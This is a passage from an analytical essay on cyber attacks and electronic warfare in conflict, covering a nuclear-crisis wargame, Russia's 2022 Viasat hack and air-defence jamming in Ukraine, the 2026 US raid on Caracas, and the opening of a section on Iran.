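| An intrusion it cannot fix | A can bluff, or B may use its weapons for fear of losing them | A can extract concessions, or B may use its weapons for fear of losing them |
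| An intrusion it fixes | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Other writers, such as Stephen Cimbala, have concentrated on the middle row, in which a government finds vulnerabilities in its warning and command systems and fires while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but they think the government might equally conclude that it is weaker than it had supposed and seek a compromise, though such a deal may not outlast the attacker's advantage. They consider a government most dangerous when it does not know about these vulnerabilities.

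They expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger state can get into the weaker one's command system and may go unnoticed. They also consider a crisis between the United States and China dangerous. They think deterrence is more likely to hold between the United States and Russia, because each is good at finding intruders, but Canopy Wing does not make them "terribly optimistic". In 2016 they wrote that North Korea had a dozen or so bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. It now has intercontinental missiles, so the consequences of a failed cyber attack would be much worse.

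The reasoning is sound only if the secret lasts through a crisis, and a disaffected airman gave away the secret of Canopy Wing. Some advantages can also be revealed. During the Cold War the United States let the Soviet Union know that it could sink missile submarines, but did not reveal exactly how. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that some malicious code might be buried too deeply for the target to remove in time, so the attacker could reveal it and bargain. Nuclear states also know that somebody may be inside their networks. Gartzke and Lindsay reply that such states will still tend to underestimate the damage, which is plausible but hard to check because no such crisis has taken place.

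### Playing it out

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study how people would behave if they had such an attack available. They ran it twelve times over about two years: online, in Norway, Thailand and Argentina, and at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States. The 580 players formed 115 teams. About 71 percent of the players were American and 56 percent had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only about one in six called themselves nuclear experts, and a similar share called themselves cyber experts.

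Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country called Our State, with roles such as head of state and defence minister. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region, declared that it now ruled the region and hinted at nuclear war. In the second, it invaded Our State, and players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first. After each briefing, the team wrote a plan, partly by choosing from sixteen possible actions, and its members answered a survey. The exercise took about three hours.

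The researchers randomly gave each team an "exploit" card, a "vulnerability" card, both, or neither. Teams with the exploit card learned that they had a new way to attack Other State's nuclear command system. The attack had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last. Teams with the vulnerability card learned that Other State had the same kind of attack ready against them, and that it was unclear how to fix the problem. Everything else was the same for every team.

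| Cards | Nuclear alert, uprising | Used exploit, uprising | Used exploit, invasion | Used nuclear weapons, invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons during the uprising. Only 9 percent did after the invasion, and all of them held an exploit. That is only about ten teams, but if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all of them would be in the half of the sample that had one would be well under one in a hundred. The other differences in the table are less certain. With fewer than thirty teams in each group, the gaps between 41 and 28 percent on alert and between 21 and 11 percent in nuclear use could easily be due to chance.

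The exploit also seems to have encouraged attacks by other means. After the invasion, 43 teams wrote about attacking Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, nineteen combined it with conventional attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned not to use it. None of those four had an exploit card. Players with the card described it as an opening for bombers, much as Gartzke and Lindsay had predicted. One player suggested a disarming strike, using the cyber attack to take away Other State's second strike and then to "overwhelm them with our nuke", but the rest of the team overruled the idea.

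Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The exploit and vulnerability cards used almost the same cautious wording, yet players tended to trust the attack they held and play down the one they faced. The most striking evidence comes from the teams without an exploit, whose card said they had no access to Other State's command system. After the invasion, a little over 30 percent of them still included a cyber attack on that system in their plans, and many of those made it central.

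For the teams that did hold the card, "overconfidence" is harder to establish. The researchers had told them that the attack would probably work, and they faced an invader who might be about to use nuclear weapons, so using it may have been a reasonable gamble. But some of these teams based a whole campaign on the attack, and "a high probability" of success is well short of the near-certainty that a disarming strike requires.

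### Doubt and delegation

Fear of being hacked tended to make teams more restrained, contrary to what many scholars expected. None of the teams that had only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and after the invasion they were the least likely to go on alert. Of the players who answered surveys for these teams, 60 percent during the uprising and 48 percent after the invasion said that the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player had "doubts" about whether the team's deterrent was real. These results lend some support to Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion that a government may become more cautious when it learns of its weakness.

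The vulnerable teams often looked for ways to keep their weapons usable if the command system failed. Many delegated authority to fire to lower commanders or planned to automate retaliation. During the uprising, before any invasion, one team ordered part of its nuclear force to retaliate on local commanders' authority if Other State attacked with nuclear weapons or disrupted the command system. The team planned to tell Other State about the order, which might have deterred a cyber attack. But the order also meant that a computer fault could have started a nuclear war if a local commander mistook it for sabotage. The researchers support their finding about vulnerable teams mainly with quotations from plans, so it is better evidence that the temptation to delegate or automate exists than of how many governments would do so.

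### What a wargame can show

The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the totals. Players in a three-hour game know that nobody will die, which may make them reckless or may make them act as they think a responsible leader should. Either way, it affects teams with and without an exploit, so it cannot easily explain why only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. But it does make the 9 percent unreliable as a forecast. Teams seem to have restrained some members, as real cabinets might. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

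No team in the game was vulnerable without knowing it, which is the position that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most. Several teams wanted to use the exploit partly to signal strength. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, that plan would fail if the other side found the intrusion and repaired it, but the players had no live opponent who could do so. No overconfident team had to learn that its attack had failed, or that a submarine had already received its orders.

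Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose a very powerful exploit. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change how leaders behave in a crisis, and they wanted to know whether even an extreme one would. They write that a real attack this powerful is unlikely to exist unless the target has a highly centralised command system with very few back-ups. The organisers gave players the exploit on a card, so the players did not have to find a way in, test the code or check that it was still in place. A real leader might likewise have only a briefing from an intelligence agency that had never been able to try the attack on the real system.

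## Russia's opening attacks on Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Unlike the wargame's players, it had to build its own cyber attacks. Ukraine was a large country that had been fighting Russia since 2014, and its allies had warned it repeatedly. It had no nuclear weapons, but it had about sixty anti-aircraft missile batteries. Russia planned a ten-day invasion, so it needed to suppress the batteries for much longer than the few hours Israel had needed over Syria in 2007. Russian hackers disabled much of a satellite network, and Russian jammers blinded missile batteries around Kyiv, but the batteries were already recovering on the second day.

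Russian cyberattacks do not seem to have directly disabled any Ukrainian weapon. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, found no publicly known case of Russian hackers disabling Ukrainian military equipment in the field. One possible exception is a report in The Economist that they had at some point disrupted unspecified military "networks" or "kit". Much of Ukraine's equipment was Soviet and presumably had little connection to any network. The hackers attacked communications instead.

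### The Viasat attack

The American company Viasat owns KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband to more than 100,000 customers in Europe and the Middle East. Reuters found government contracts showing that Ukrainian military and police units were among the customers, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Each customer has a modem that exchanges signals with the satellite, and the operator manages the modems from the ground.

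The attackers broke into the ground network, not the satellite. On the afternoon of 23 February, after several failed attempts, they got through a remote-login system at a management centre in Turin, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. Within hours they had reached servers that gave them control over the modems. They then sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data that a modem needs to connect, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*. Like the Siemens controllers at Natanz, the modems carried out the commands because these came through the proper channel. One management network controlled all the modems, which made this a common-mode failure.

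The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. They took over thousands of modems and used them to flood the network with requests, so that customers could not get their modems back online. When Viasat stopped the flood, the attackers targeted particular terminals.

Many of the Viasat modems disabled in the attack probably failed shortly after the shooting had started, although most accounts place the attack an hour before the invasion. Viasat logged the first malicious traffic at 5.02 a.m. Kyiv time and the largest loss of modems between about 6.15 and 7.00. Kim Zetter, in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, puts the first Russian missiles at around the same time as the hack.

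Between 40,000 and 45,000 modems went offline, including most of those active in Ukraine, but the great majority were elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept turning. Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on the service. In May 2022 the United States and European governments blamed Russia for the attack.

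Viasat says it had fully stabilised the network within several days, but this did not restore the disabled modems. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said they were "down and down hard". Some could be repaired over the air. Others needed a factory reset, so Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Some customers were still offline more than two weeks later. In the Joint Chiefs' terms, the attack disrupted the modems without destroying them.

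The Viasat attack was also much easier than Stuxnet. According to CyberScoop, Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, thought it had taken less preparation than people assumed, since the attackers had not tampered with suppliers or the modems' built-in software. Viasat's security chief said in 2023 that better routine security could probably have stopped the simpler part of the attack. The company still did not know then how the hackers had first got into the login system, and it had considered whether an insider helped them.

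### How much the army lost

On 15 March Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the hack had caused "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war (Euronews, 2022). Journalists took him to mean military communications. Some months later he told Zetter that the hack had not significantly affected these, because the army relied mainly on landlines and had lost only a backup. Zetter checked a recording of the press conference and found that Zhora's original answer had not mentioned the army, so he may not have changed his story.

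Critics of this explanation told Zetter that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front. If Russia was jamming their radios, the soldiers would have needed satellites or mobile phones, and ordinary mobile calls are not secure. Ukrainian commanders who defended Kyiv have described losing contact with their troops. Colonel Leonid Khoda of the 1st Tank Brigade told The Washington Post that military communications were "completely paralyzed". But the commanders blamed jamming and did not mention Viasat. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to matter much, and that the mobile network never went down.

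Zhora and the commanders may both be right. Zhora said the outage had not stopped Ukraine's forces from coordinating with one another or with the country's leaders. That could be true of the army as a whole even if some units at the front lost contact. Khoda's brigade, for example, was fighting near Chernihiv, surrounded by Russian forces. Bateman thinks it plausible that losing Viasat made things worse for such units, because a backup is most valuable when the main system has failed. This seems fair, though Ukraine has had reason to play down its losses and nobody has published a count of the military terminals that failed.

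Viasat was one of many targets. A few hours before that attack, hackers had hit Ukrainian government computers with HermeticWiper, a program that erases data, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). Microsoft counted 22 organisations that faced destructive attacks in the first week. Over the next five weeks the rate fell to about three attacks a week, and by mid-April to one a week. Russia also produced new kinds of destructive malware much more slowly than at the start, and its hackers seem to have used up in days what they had spent months preparing.

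### Jamming, decoys and missiles

The attack on Ukraine's air defences helped the invasion more than the hacking did. The best accounts are two studies by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, though both give only the Ukrainian side. *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (Bronk, Reynolds and Watling, 2022) draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and on captured Russian weapons. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi and colleagues) uses data from Ukraine's General Staff, much of it still secret, and RUSI calls it "testimony" rather than an academic study.

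The Russians began by jamming radars and launching decoys, pilotless aircraft meant to overload the defences with false targets. Cruise and ballistic missiles followed. Russian aircraft then flew about 140 sorties a day, up to 300 kilometres into Ukraine. In three days they attacked more than 100 radars, bases, ammunition stores and missile positions.

Russian jamming was most effective north of Kyiv and towards Chernihiv, where it disrupted the radars of two Soviet-designed missile systems, the long-range S-300 and the medium-range Buk. In the south, missiles and bombs destroyed or suppressed most of the air defences around Kherson and Mykolaiv. Strikes also damaged long-range warning radars across the country. The Russians destroyed two sites along the Dnipro, opening a gap through which helicopters could carry troops from Belarus to Hostomel, an airfield outside Kyiv.

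Many Ukrainian air defense batteries survived but could not work together, so for the first 24 hours they fought largely alone, firing at whatever came within range. Ukraine intercepted about 12 to 18 percent of Russian cruise missiles in the first phase of the war and 40 to 60 percent in the next phase.

Ukraine's fighter aircraft had to defend most of the country for the first few days, although they were technically inferior and sometimes outnumbered by fifteen to two. Soldiers shot down two of the first ten helicopters to reach Hostomel, using shoulder-fired missiles, which do not depend on radar that an enemy can jam.

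### Why the batteries came back

On the second and third days, Ukrainian crews reset their jammed radars and moved their batteries. They could do this because jamming does no lasting damage and the Russians had destroyed too few of the radars while they were jammed. Zabrodskyi and colleagues estimate that in the first 48 hours Russia attacked about 75 percent of Ukraine's stationary air-defence sites but only about 10 percent of the mobile ones.

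Slow targeting was part of the reason. Russian planners struck the deepest targets first and worked back towards the front, which gave the most mobile units the longest time to leave. Some of the sites they bombed had not been military positions for years. When they spotted a battery in a new place, they added the new position to their target list without removing the old one, and missiles often arrived after the battery had moved again.

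Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that the Russian air force also made mistakes in its jamming because it had not fully appreciated improvements to Ukraine's radars. Ukraine had replaced some Soviet models with the 35D6M, which can follow 300 targets at a range of 360 kilometres. The older model could follow 32 at 150 kilometres. The new radar is also much quicker to set up or pack away.

Russian jamming also disrupted Russian troops' own communications. Most units had received their orders only a day before the invasion. They had no coherent communications plan, many had not exchanged encryption keys, and some of their radios contained cheap Chinese parts without military-grade encryption. The jammers that had worked well against Ukrainian radars made these problems worse. According to Bronk and colleagues, Russia's inability to talk to its own ground forces became a bigger threat to the operation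 than Ukrainian missiles, and after two days the jamming units began to cut back sharply. The defence analyst Bryan Clark, as summarised by Asia Times, adds that Russian columns were moving along several routes with Ukrainian units scattered among them, so there was no clear area in which to jam only the enemy.

By early March, Ukraine's Buk crews were appearing without warning, firing and driving off, usually in a single launcher vehicle with its own radar. Russian pilots had to fly very low to avoid them, which brought them within range of shoulder-fired missiles that shot down at least eight jets in a week. Pilots began refusing to fly beyond Ukrainian lines by day, and Russia gave up such flights altogether in April.

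Russia was slow to realise how little it had destroyed. Its officers tended to assume that any attack carried out had succeeded, and looked for confirmation in pilots' reports, satellite pictures and intercepted Ukrainian messages. To falsify the satellite pictures, Ukrainian troops photographed wrecked hangars, printed the damage on sheets and sheltered aircraft underneath. They also announced over the radio that working air-defence sites were out of action, and Russian pilots then planned routes past those sites. Many pilots had flown without jamming pods in the opening phase because commanders believed the missile strikes had already dealt with the defences.

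### What Ukraine had ready

Ukraine started moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion and dispersed its aircraft and air-defence systems hours before. The dispersal probably saved more of the air defences than anything done afterwards. Russian strikes seriously damaged even the truck-mounted S-300s where batteries had too little warning or lacked the spare parts to move. Because the moves came late, some Ukrainian army units were still on the road when the Russians arrived.

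Foreign specialists had helped to clear Ukrainian networks. US Cyber Command sent a team on 2 December 2021 to look for intruders and weaknesses. Within two weeks its leader, a Marine Corps major, had reported that the team would stay over the holidays. *Advance work in Ukraine blunted Russian cyber advantage, US says* (Demarest, 2022) reports that General Paul Nakasone, who ran the command, later called such work "a contributing factor" in Russia's poor results but not the main reason for them. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET stopped an attack on the electricity grid that, by Zhora's account, would have cut off power to up to two million people.

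Repairs were fast. When hackers struck Ukrtelecom, the largest landline operator, in late March, the company cut off most of its private and business customers to keep the military connected. Connectivity fell by 85 percent but was mostly restored the next day. Ukraine's telephone and internet services belong to many companies with separate equipment, so an attack on one rarely affects the rest.

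Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, became very important, but its terminals began to arrive only four days after the Viasat hack, when the missile batteries were already recovering. Until then Ukraine had to manage with the landlines, mobile phones and couriers it already had. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing Russian Network Warfare Through the Lens of the Ukraine Conflict* (2026) gives Starlink a leading role, which overstates how much replacement satellite links helped in the first days.

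### A bad attacker or a good defender?

Some writers conclude that Russia wasted a good opportunity. Its leaders expected a short war, and Google analysts cited by Chatham House found that its hackers had used up access gained months earlier without keeping any in reserve. Chinese scholars have stressed problems with Russia's organisation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Cyber Lessons from Russia's War in Ukraine*, Wu Dahui of Tsinghua University blames the lack of a unified cyber command and habits left over from Soviet signals intelligence, and two researchers at Nanjing University wrote in early 2026 of a technology gap with the West. This diagnosis is convenient for China because its forces could hope to avoid the same mistakes.

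The best evidence for this view is that Russia improved. From April 2022 its forces were concentrated in the east and had time to coordinate. They used drones to get Ukrainian batteries to switch on their radars, then jammed the radars and hit the batteries with artillery or missiles before they could leave. Ukraine had to pull its Buks back from the front. Russia was using much the same kinds of equipment that had failed around Kyiv, although it was now attacking batteries near a fairly stable front line and was no longer trying to control the airspace over the whole country.

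Hacking prepared over months also had better results later in the war. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *The First Full-Scale Cyber War*, Russian hackers entered Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, in March 2023 and waited until December to wipe most of its core systems. The attack succeeded even though Kyivstar had invested heavily in security and Ukraine had been at war for almost two years.

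The case for the defender rests partly on the Viasat attack, which largely went to plan. The hackers disabled most of the network's active modems in Ukraine and hampered the repairs. If headquarters could still give orders, it was because they had other ways to do so, and better hacking of the same network would have changed little. The attacks on air defences also support this case, because the same planners targeted both stationary and mobile ones, and far more of the stationary ones came under fire.

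In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine blocked the unauthorized Starlink terminals that Russian units had come to depend on. The units had no good alternative, and Russia was also restricting Telegram, the messaging service its soldiers used as a substitute for military communications. According to Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory*, US intelligence judged that the cut-off immediately reduced Russia's ability to coordinate reconnaissance, and that Ukraine regained territory afterwards. SpaceX turned off its own service, which is far easier than hacking it, and the Telegram restrictions make it hard to measure the effect of losing Starlink alone.

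Russia has also had years to correct its mistakes. Estonia's state cyber authority, RIA, writes in *War in Ukraine's cyberspace* that long exposure to attack has hardened Ukraine's networks, and that 2025 was the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major effect on society. It warns against reading much into one good year, because serious attacks take a long time to prepare in secret.

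Bad planning explains more of the failure against the air defences. Jamming gave Russia an opening of a day or two, in which an air force with current target lists and working radios could have destroyed many more batteries, mainly with missiles and bombs. Preparation and alternatives explain more of why the hacking achieved so little, and Bateman doubts that Russia's cyber operations would have been much more useful even if several of its disadvantages had been reversed. The German research institute SWP gives reasons that would apply to any attacker: malware takes a long time to develop, its effects are uncertain and can spread to other countries, and hackers and armies work at different speeds.

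Another defender might not have Ukraine's advantages. IISS's *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023) notes that governments and companies improvised much of their help to Ukraine, and finds the lessons for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan "murkier". Bateman points out that China probably has more hackers than Russia but has carried out far fewer destructive attacks, so its first cyberattacks could be larger or clumsier. Taiwan is more technologically advanced than Ukraine, but it is an island, so nobody could drive replacement terminals in across a friendly border.

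## The American raid on Caracas in January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, American helicopters flew into Caracas, and about 200 special operations troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. Venezuela had bought expensive Russian air defences but, unlike Ukraine in 2022, had done little to get them ready, and it shot down no aircraft. American officials said publicly that cyber operations had helped. Much of the press coverage credited hackers with blacking out the city, even after videos showed electricity substations full of bullet holes.

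### The approach

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the main official account at a press conference that morning, transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). Intelligence agencies had spent months learning where Maduro lived, how he moved around and what pets he had. The force was ready by early December, then waited for good weather. President Trump gave the order shortly before midnight, Caracas time. More than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases, and the helicopters crossed the sea at 100 feet, low enough to stay hidden from distant radars.

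As the helicopters neared the coast, Caine said, the United States "began layering different effects" from Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies to "create a pathway". Closer to Caracas, aircraft attacked the air defences with weapons. The helicopters used the mountains as cover, reached Maduro's compound at 2.01 a.m. and were back over the sea by 4.29. Gunfire hit one of them, a Chinook, and wounded its pilot, according to CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Maduro's Capture* (2026). About 75 people died on the ground, including 32 Cubans guarding Maduro.

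The US force included Growlers, the Navy's jamming aircraft. They probably came from the carrier Gerald R. Ford and carried pods that jam both radars and communications, according to Fabey's *EA-18Gs helped disable Venezuelan air defences during US attack*. The United States also fired anti-radiation missiles, which steer towards radar transmissions. The research group Bellingcat found that one of them killed a woman when it exploded near an apartment block in coastal Catia La Mar. Some of the jamming may have come from the ground. Modern War Institute's *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid* cites reports that the United States had recruited a source close to Maduro and that a network of agents had placed jammers beforehand.

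### How layering works

In military usage, "effects" are the results of any action against a target, including bombing and hacking. Layering effects means attacking the same enemy function in several ways, timed so that one method prepares the way for another or makes up for its failure. An air-defence battery, for example, needs a warning, a working radar, an order to fire and a launcher. Hackers might interrupt the warning, jammers might blind the radar, and a missile might destroy the launcher.

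A hypothetical example shows why commanders like this method. Suppose jamming and a missile strike each have an 80 percent chance of stopping a particular battery from firing at the helicopters, and a cyber attack has a 50 percent chance. If the three succeed or fail independently, the battery will fire 4 percent of the time without the cyber attack (0.2 × 0.2) and 2 percent of the time with it. Halving the risk makes the cyber attack worthwhile for a helicopter pilot, even though the same code used alone would let the battery fire half the time. But the battery would have failed to fire 96 percent of the time without the cyber attack, so its failure is almost no evidence that the code worked.

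In practice, layers also affect one another. Callum Kaye, a defence analyst quoted in Army Technology's *Why did Venezuela's air defence fail in US Caracas raid* (2026), says that jamming forced Venezuelan radar operators to transmit at higher power, which revealed their positions to anti-radiation missiles. But one layer can also hinder another, because an anti-radiation missile has no signal to follow if hackers have switched off the radar.

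Somebody therefore has to plan the layers together. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's new 'non-kinetic effects cell' bolsters Gen. Caine's goal* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Ryan Messer told senators the Joint Staff had been building a "non-kinetic effects cell" in the six months before the raid, to fit cyber operations and jamming into its plans. Messer said such specialists used to sit in a back room, and planners usually asked little of them until late in the process. Breaking Defense's *Venezuela operation relied on little-known cyber center, official says* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Heidi Berg, who commands the Navy's cyber forces, credited another joint centre that does a similar job. The United States has used the same method against Iran.

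### The blackout

At the press conference Trump said that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise". The New York Times then reported, citing officials briefed on the operation, that a cyberattack had cut power to the capital and shown that the Pentagon could also let the power come back on. The Takshashila Institution's *Chasing the Cyber Enigma in Venezuela* quotes the report. Such an attack would leave the grid intact, which would appeal to a government that hoped to work with Venezuela's next leaders.

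On 4 January the state power company, Corpoelec, announced that an attack had severely damaged two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and put four transmission lines out of service. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in war, reproduces the statement and gives the exact location of both sites. Videos showed large bullet holes, blown doors, leaking oil and wrecked equipment, and a third substation burned at Fort Tiuna, the military complex where Maduro was staying. In CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026), grid engineers and military experts who saw the material said the physical damage alone could account for the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a security firm for the electricity industry, asked why anyone shooting up substations would "need cyber again".

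The places that lost power also point to the substations. Venezuela's energy ministry said that Panamericana feeds the Nueva Granada, Caricuao, Prado de María, Escuela Militar and Coche circuits, and all five appear in Corpoelec's lists of areas that lost power. An infrastructure security expert quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) said that power failed only in certain areas where the operation took place, unlike in Venezuela's many ordinary blackouts. That is good evidence of a deliberate attack, but it doesn't show that the attackers used code, because wrecking a substation also cuts power only to the districts it serves.

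If hackers only open a circuit breaker, engineers can often close it again quickly. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose team works in the country, told CyberScoop that power came back within minutes in very few areas and that the rest waited a couple of hours. Some waited much longer, and on 4 January Corpoelec still listed more than 40 districts and neighbourhoods without electricity. Neither Aguana nor Miller found signs of a citywide blackout. Power may have returned by design in a few places, but Venezuelan repair crews had to restore it in most of the affected areas.

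RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026) adds another possible cause, graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment much as Canopy Wing's carbon fibres were supposed to. It treats their use as fact, but SecurityWeek reports only that military experts in the press thought the United States might have used one.

The Americans probably did not rely on the grid failing. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* (2026) includes satellite pictures of a destroyed building at Fort Tiuna that seems to have held emergency generators for the bunkers. Hackers who cut off the mains would have left those generators running. CSIS also writes that the United States did not strike electrical infrastructure as it had in Iraq in 1991 and 2003. The attack was indeed smaller, but the substations were evidently targets.

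The grid was attacked deliberately. A physical attack is proven and was enough to cause most of the outages, but it is quite plausible that there was a cyberattack too. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, called the grid "an easy cyber target" and suggested that hackers might have acted first so that more of the missiles got through. Control-room records could settle the question by showing whether breakers opened before the first explosion, but no such records are public. The Venezuelan government said missiles had done the damage, although Maduro had accused the United States of a cyberattack when most of the country lost power in 2019. Most experts blamed that outage on a fire and years of neglect.

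### Radars that may not have been on

The evidence of a cyber attack on the radars is weaker still. The New York Times, again citing anonymous sources, reported that cyber weapons had interfered with air-defence radar, and later in January it reported that they had also interfered with handheld radios. If this is true, the raid is the best-supported example yet of what Suter was said to do over Syria in 2007. But the published accounts do not identify the radar or explain how anyone got into it.

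On 12 January the same newspaper had given a reason to doubt that the attackers needed to disable Venezuela's air defences. Its investigation, reprinted by Deccan Herald as *Russia's fearsome arsenal fizzled in Venezuela. Here's why*, quotes four current and former American officials as saying that Venezuela could not maintain its long-range S-300 missiles or its medium-range Buks. Neither system was connected to radar when the helicopters arrived. Videos from Catia La Mar showed Buk launchers and a command vehicle wrecked inside warehouses, where they had apparently been stored. At La Carlota air base in Caracas, a Buk had stood in the open without camouflage. Yaser Trujillo, a military analyst in Venezuela, said that the detection radar was not switched on and that troops had not dispersed. CSIS adds that the S-300s may have been out of service, and that Venezuela's Chinese search radars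 may not have worked properly with its Russian missiles.

This is hard to reconcile with Kaye's description of operators turning up the power, because nobody can jam a radar that is off. The anti-radiation missile in Catia La Mar suggests that American crews found at least one radar transmitting, or expected to, although they can also fire such missiles as a precaution. Perhaps some of the search radars were working but were disconnected from the missile batteries. If so, jamming or hacking would have reduced Venezuela's warning time, but this would have made little difference to the batteries, which could not have received the warning anyway.

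A disconnected battery may still be able to fight. Ukraine's Buk crews fought in 2022 with single launchers that had their own radars, and they survived largely by moving. In Breaking Defense's *After US raid on Venezuela, analysts weigh lessons about Russian air defenses* (2026), missile-defence specialist Ralph Savelsberg makes this comparison and says the Americans would have known exactly where to strike unless Venezuela had also been moving its launchers.

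### What jamming and code contributed

The public evidence for each part of the attack varies a great deal.

| Means | Target | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombs | Buk launchers and communications sites | Wreckage, videos and satellite images |
| Anti-radiation missiles | Radars | Bellingcat's investigation of one explosion |
| Gunfire and explosives | Substations | Videos from identified sites |
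| Airborne jamming | Radars and communications | Caine's statement that Growlers took part |
| Jammers planted by agents | Not known | Press reports |
| Cyber attack | Grid, radars and handheld radios | Official statements that cyber "effects" took place; anonymous officials on the targets |

Official statements have added little since January. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command wrote in June that his staff had worked to "integrate cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but he named no target. Senators have heard about the cyber activities in closed session, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'* reports that Trump told an interviewer in January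 that a secret weapon called "The Discombobulator" had disrupted Venezuela's defences. His remark is too vague to identify what he meant.

RUSI concludes that even if hackers caused the blackout, this would not explain the raid's success, because jamming or missiles could have disabled the air defences whether or not the city had power. Takshashila likewise points out that armed forces usually prepare for power cuts, though outsiders do not know how well Venezuela's had prepared. CSIS gives electronic attack more credit, judging that jamming, and possibly cyber operations, had badly degraded Venezuela's command system, which reacted too late.

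Jamming and cyber attack are most likely to have mattered in the minutes before the first explosion. A bomb reveals the attack, whereas a radar that shows nothing or a radio that does not work may keep defenders confused a little longer. Caine said the force kept surprise until it crossed the last high ground before Caracas. But low flying and mountains also hide helicopters, particularly if the defenders' radars are off, as Venezuela's may have been. Jamming probably helped and the cyber attack may have, but neither seems to have been essential against defences in this condition.

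Spying through networks may have been more useful than attacking them. The National Security Agency helped locate targets and monitored signals that might reveal Venezuelan troop movements or an attempt to turn on a radar, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US developed 'non-kinetic' cell ahead of Venezuela mission to push cyber operations* (2026). If the agency could see that the radars were staying off, there was less need to hack them to protect the pilots.

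Venezuela also had weapons that did not depend on a network. Maduro had boasted of 5,000 shoulder-fired missiles, but the videos the Times examined showed only one apparent launch, which drew intense fire from American aircraft. Two American officials suggested that this response discouraged other soldiers from firing.

### Why Venezuela says little about a peer

Almost everything about the target favoured the attackers. Savelsberg notes that the American aircraft vastly outnumbered the defences. American and allied forces had studied the S-300's radars and communications for years in Syria and Ukraine, which helped them design jamming to defeat it. Tom Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at RUSI, calls older S-300s "as good as dead metal" against such an air force. But he warns against assuming the same of Russia's newer S-400, which is harder to jam. Takshashila does not rule out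 that a faction inside Venezuela's government or army helped the attackers.

The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, adds that the best American special forces are few, and that flying helicopters low over a city would be disastrous against an enemy with many drones. It considers the Growler more relevant to a major war than anything else used in the raid.

The aim was also modest. The United States set out to clear a corridor through Venezuela's air defences, as American doctrine calls for, and needed it for only a few hours. It left many sites alone, and these posed no danger to helicopters that never went near them. A disarming strike on a nuclear peer could not leave launchers alone in this way.

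## The campaigns against Iran in 2025 and 2026

Unlike Venezuela, whose soldiers barely fired at the helicopters over Caracas, Iran used its hundreds of mobile missile launchers when Israel attacked in June 2025 and again when the United States and Israel attacked together in February 2026. The two campaigns are the best test of whether an attacker can disable missiles before an enemy fires them, because outsiders can count Iran's launches even though they cannot see into its military networks. American officers have acknowledged cyber operations in both campaigns. In the second, Iran's daily missile fire fell by about 90 percent within five days, mostly because of bombing, and stayed near that lower level until the ceasefire.

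### The 2019 attack on missile-control computers

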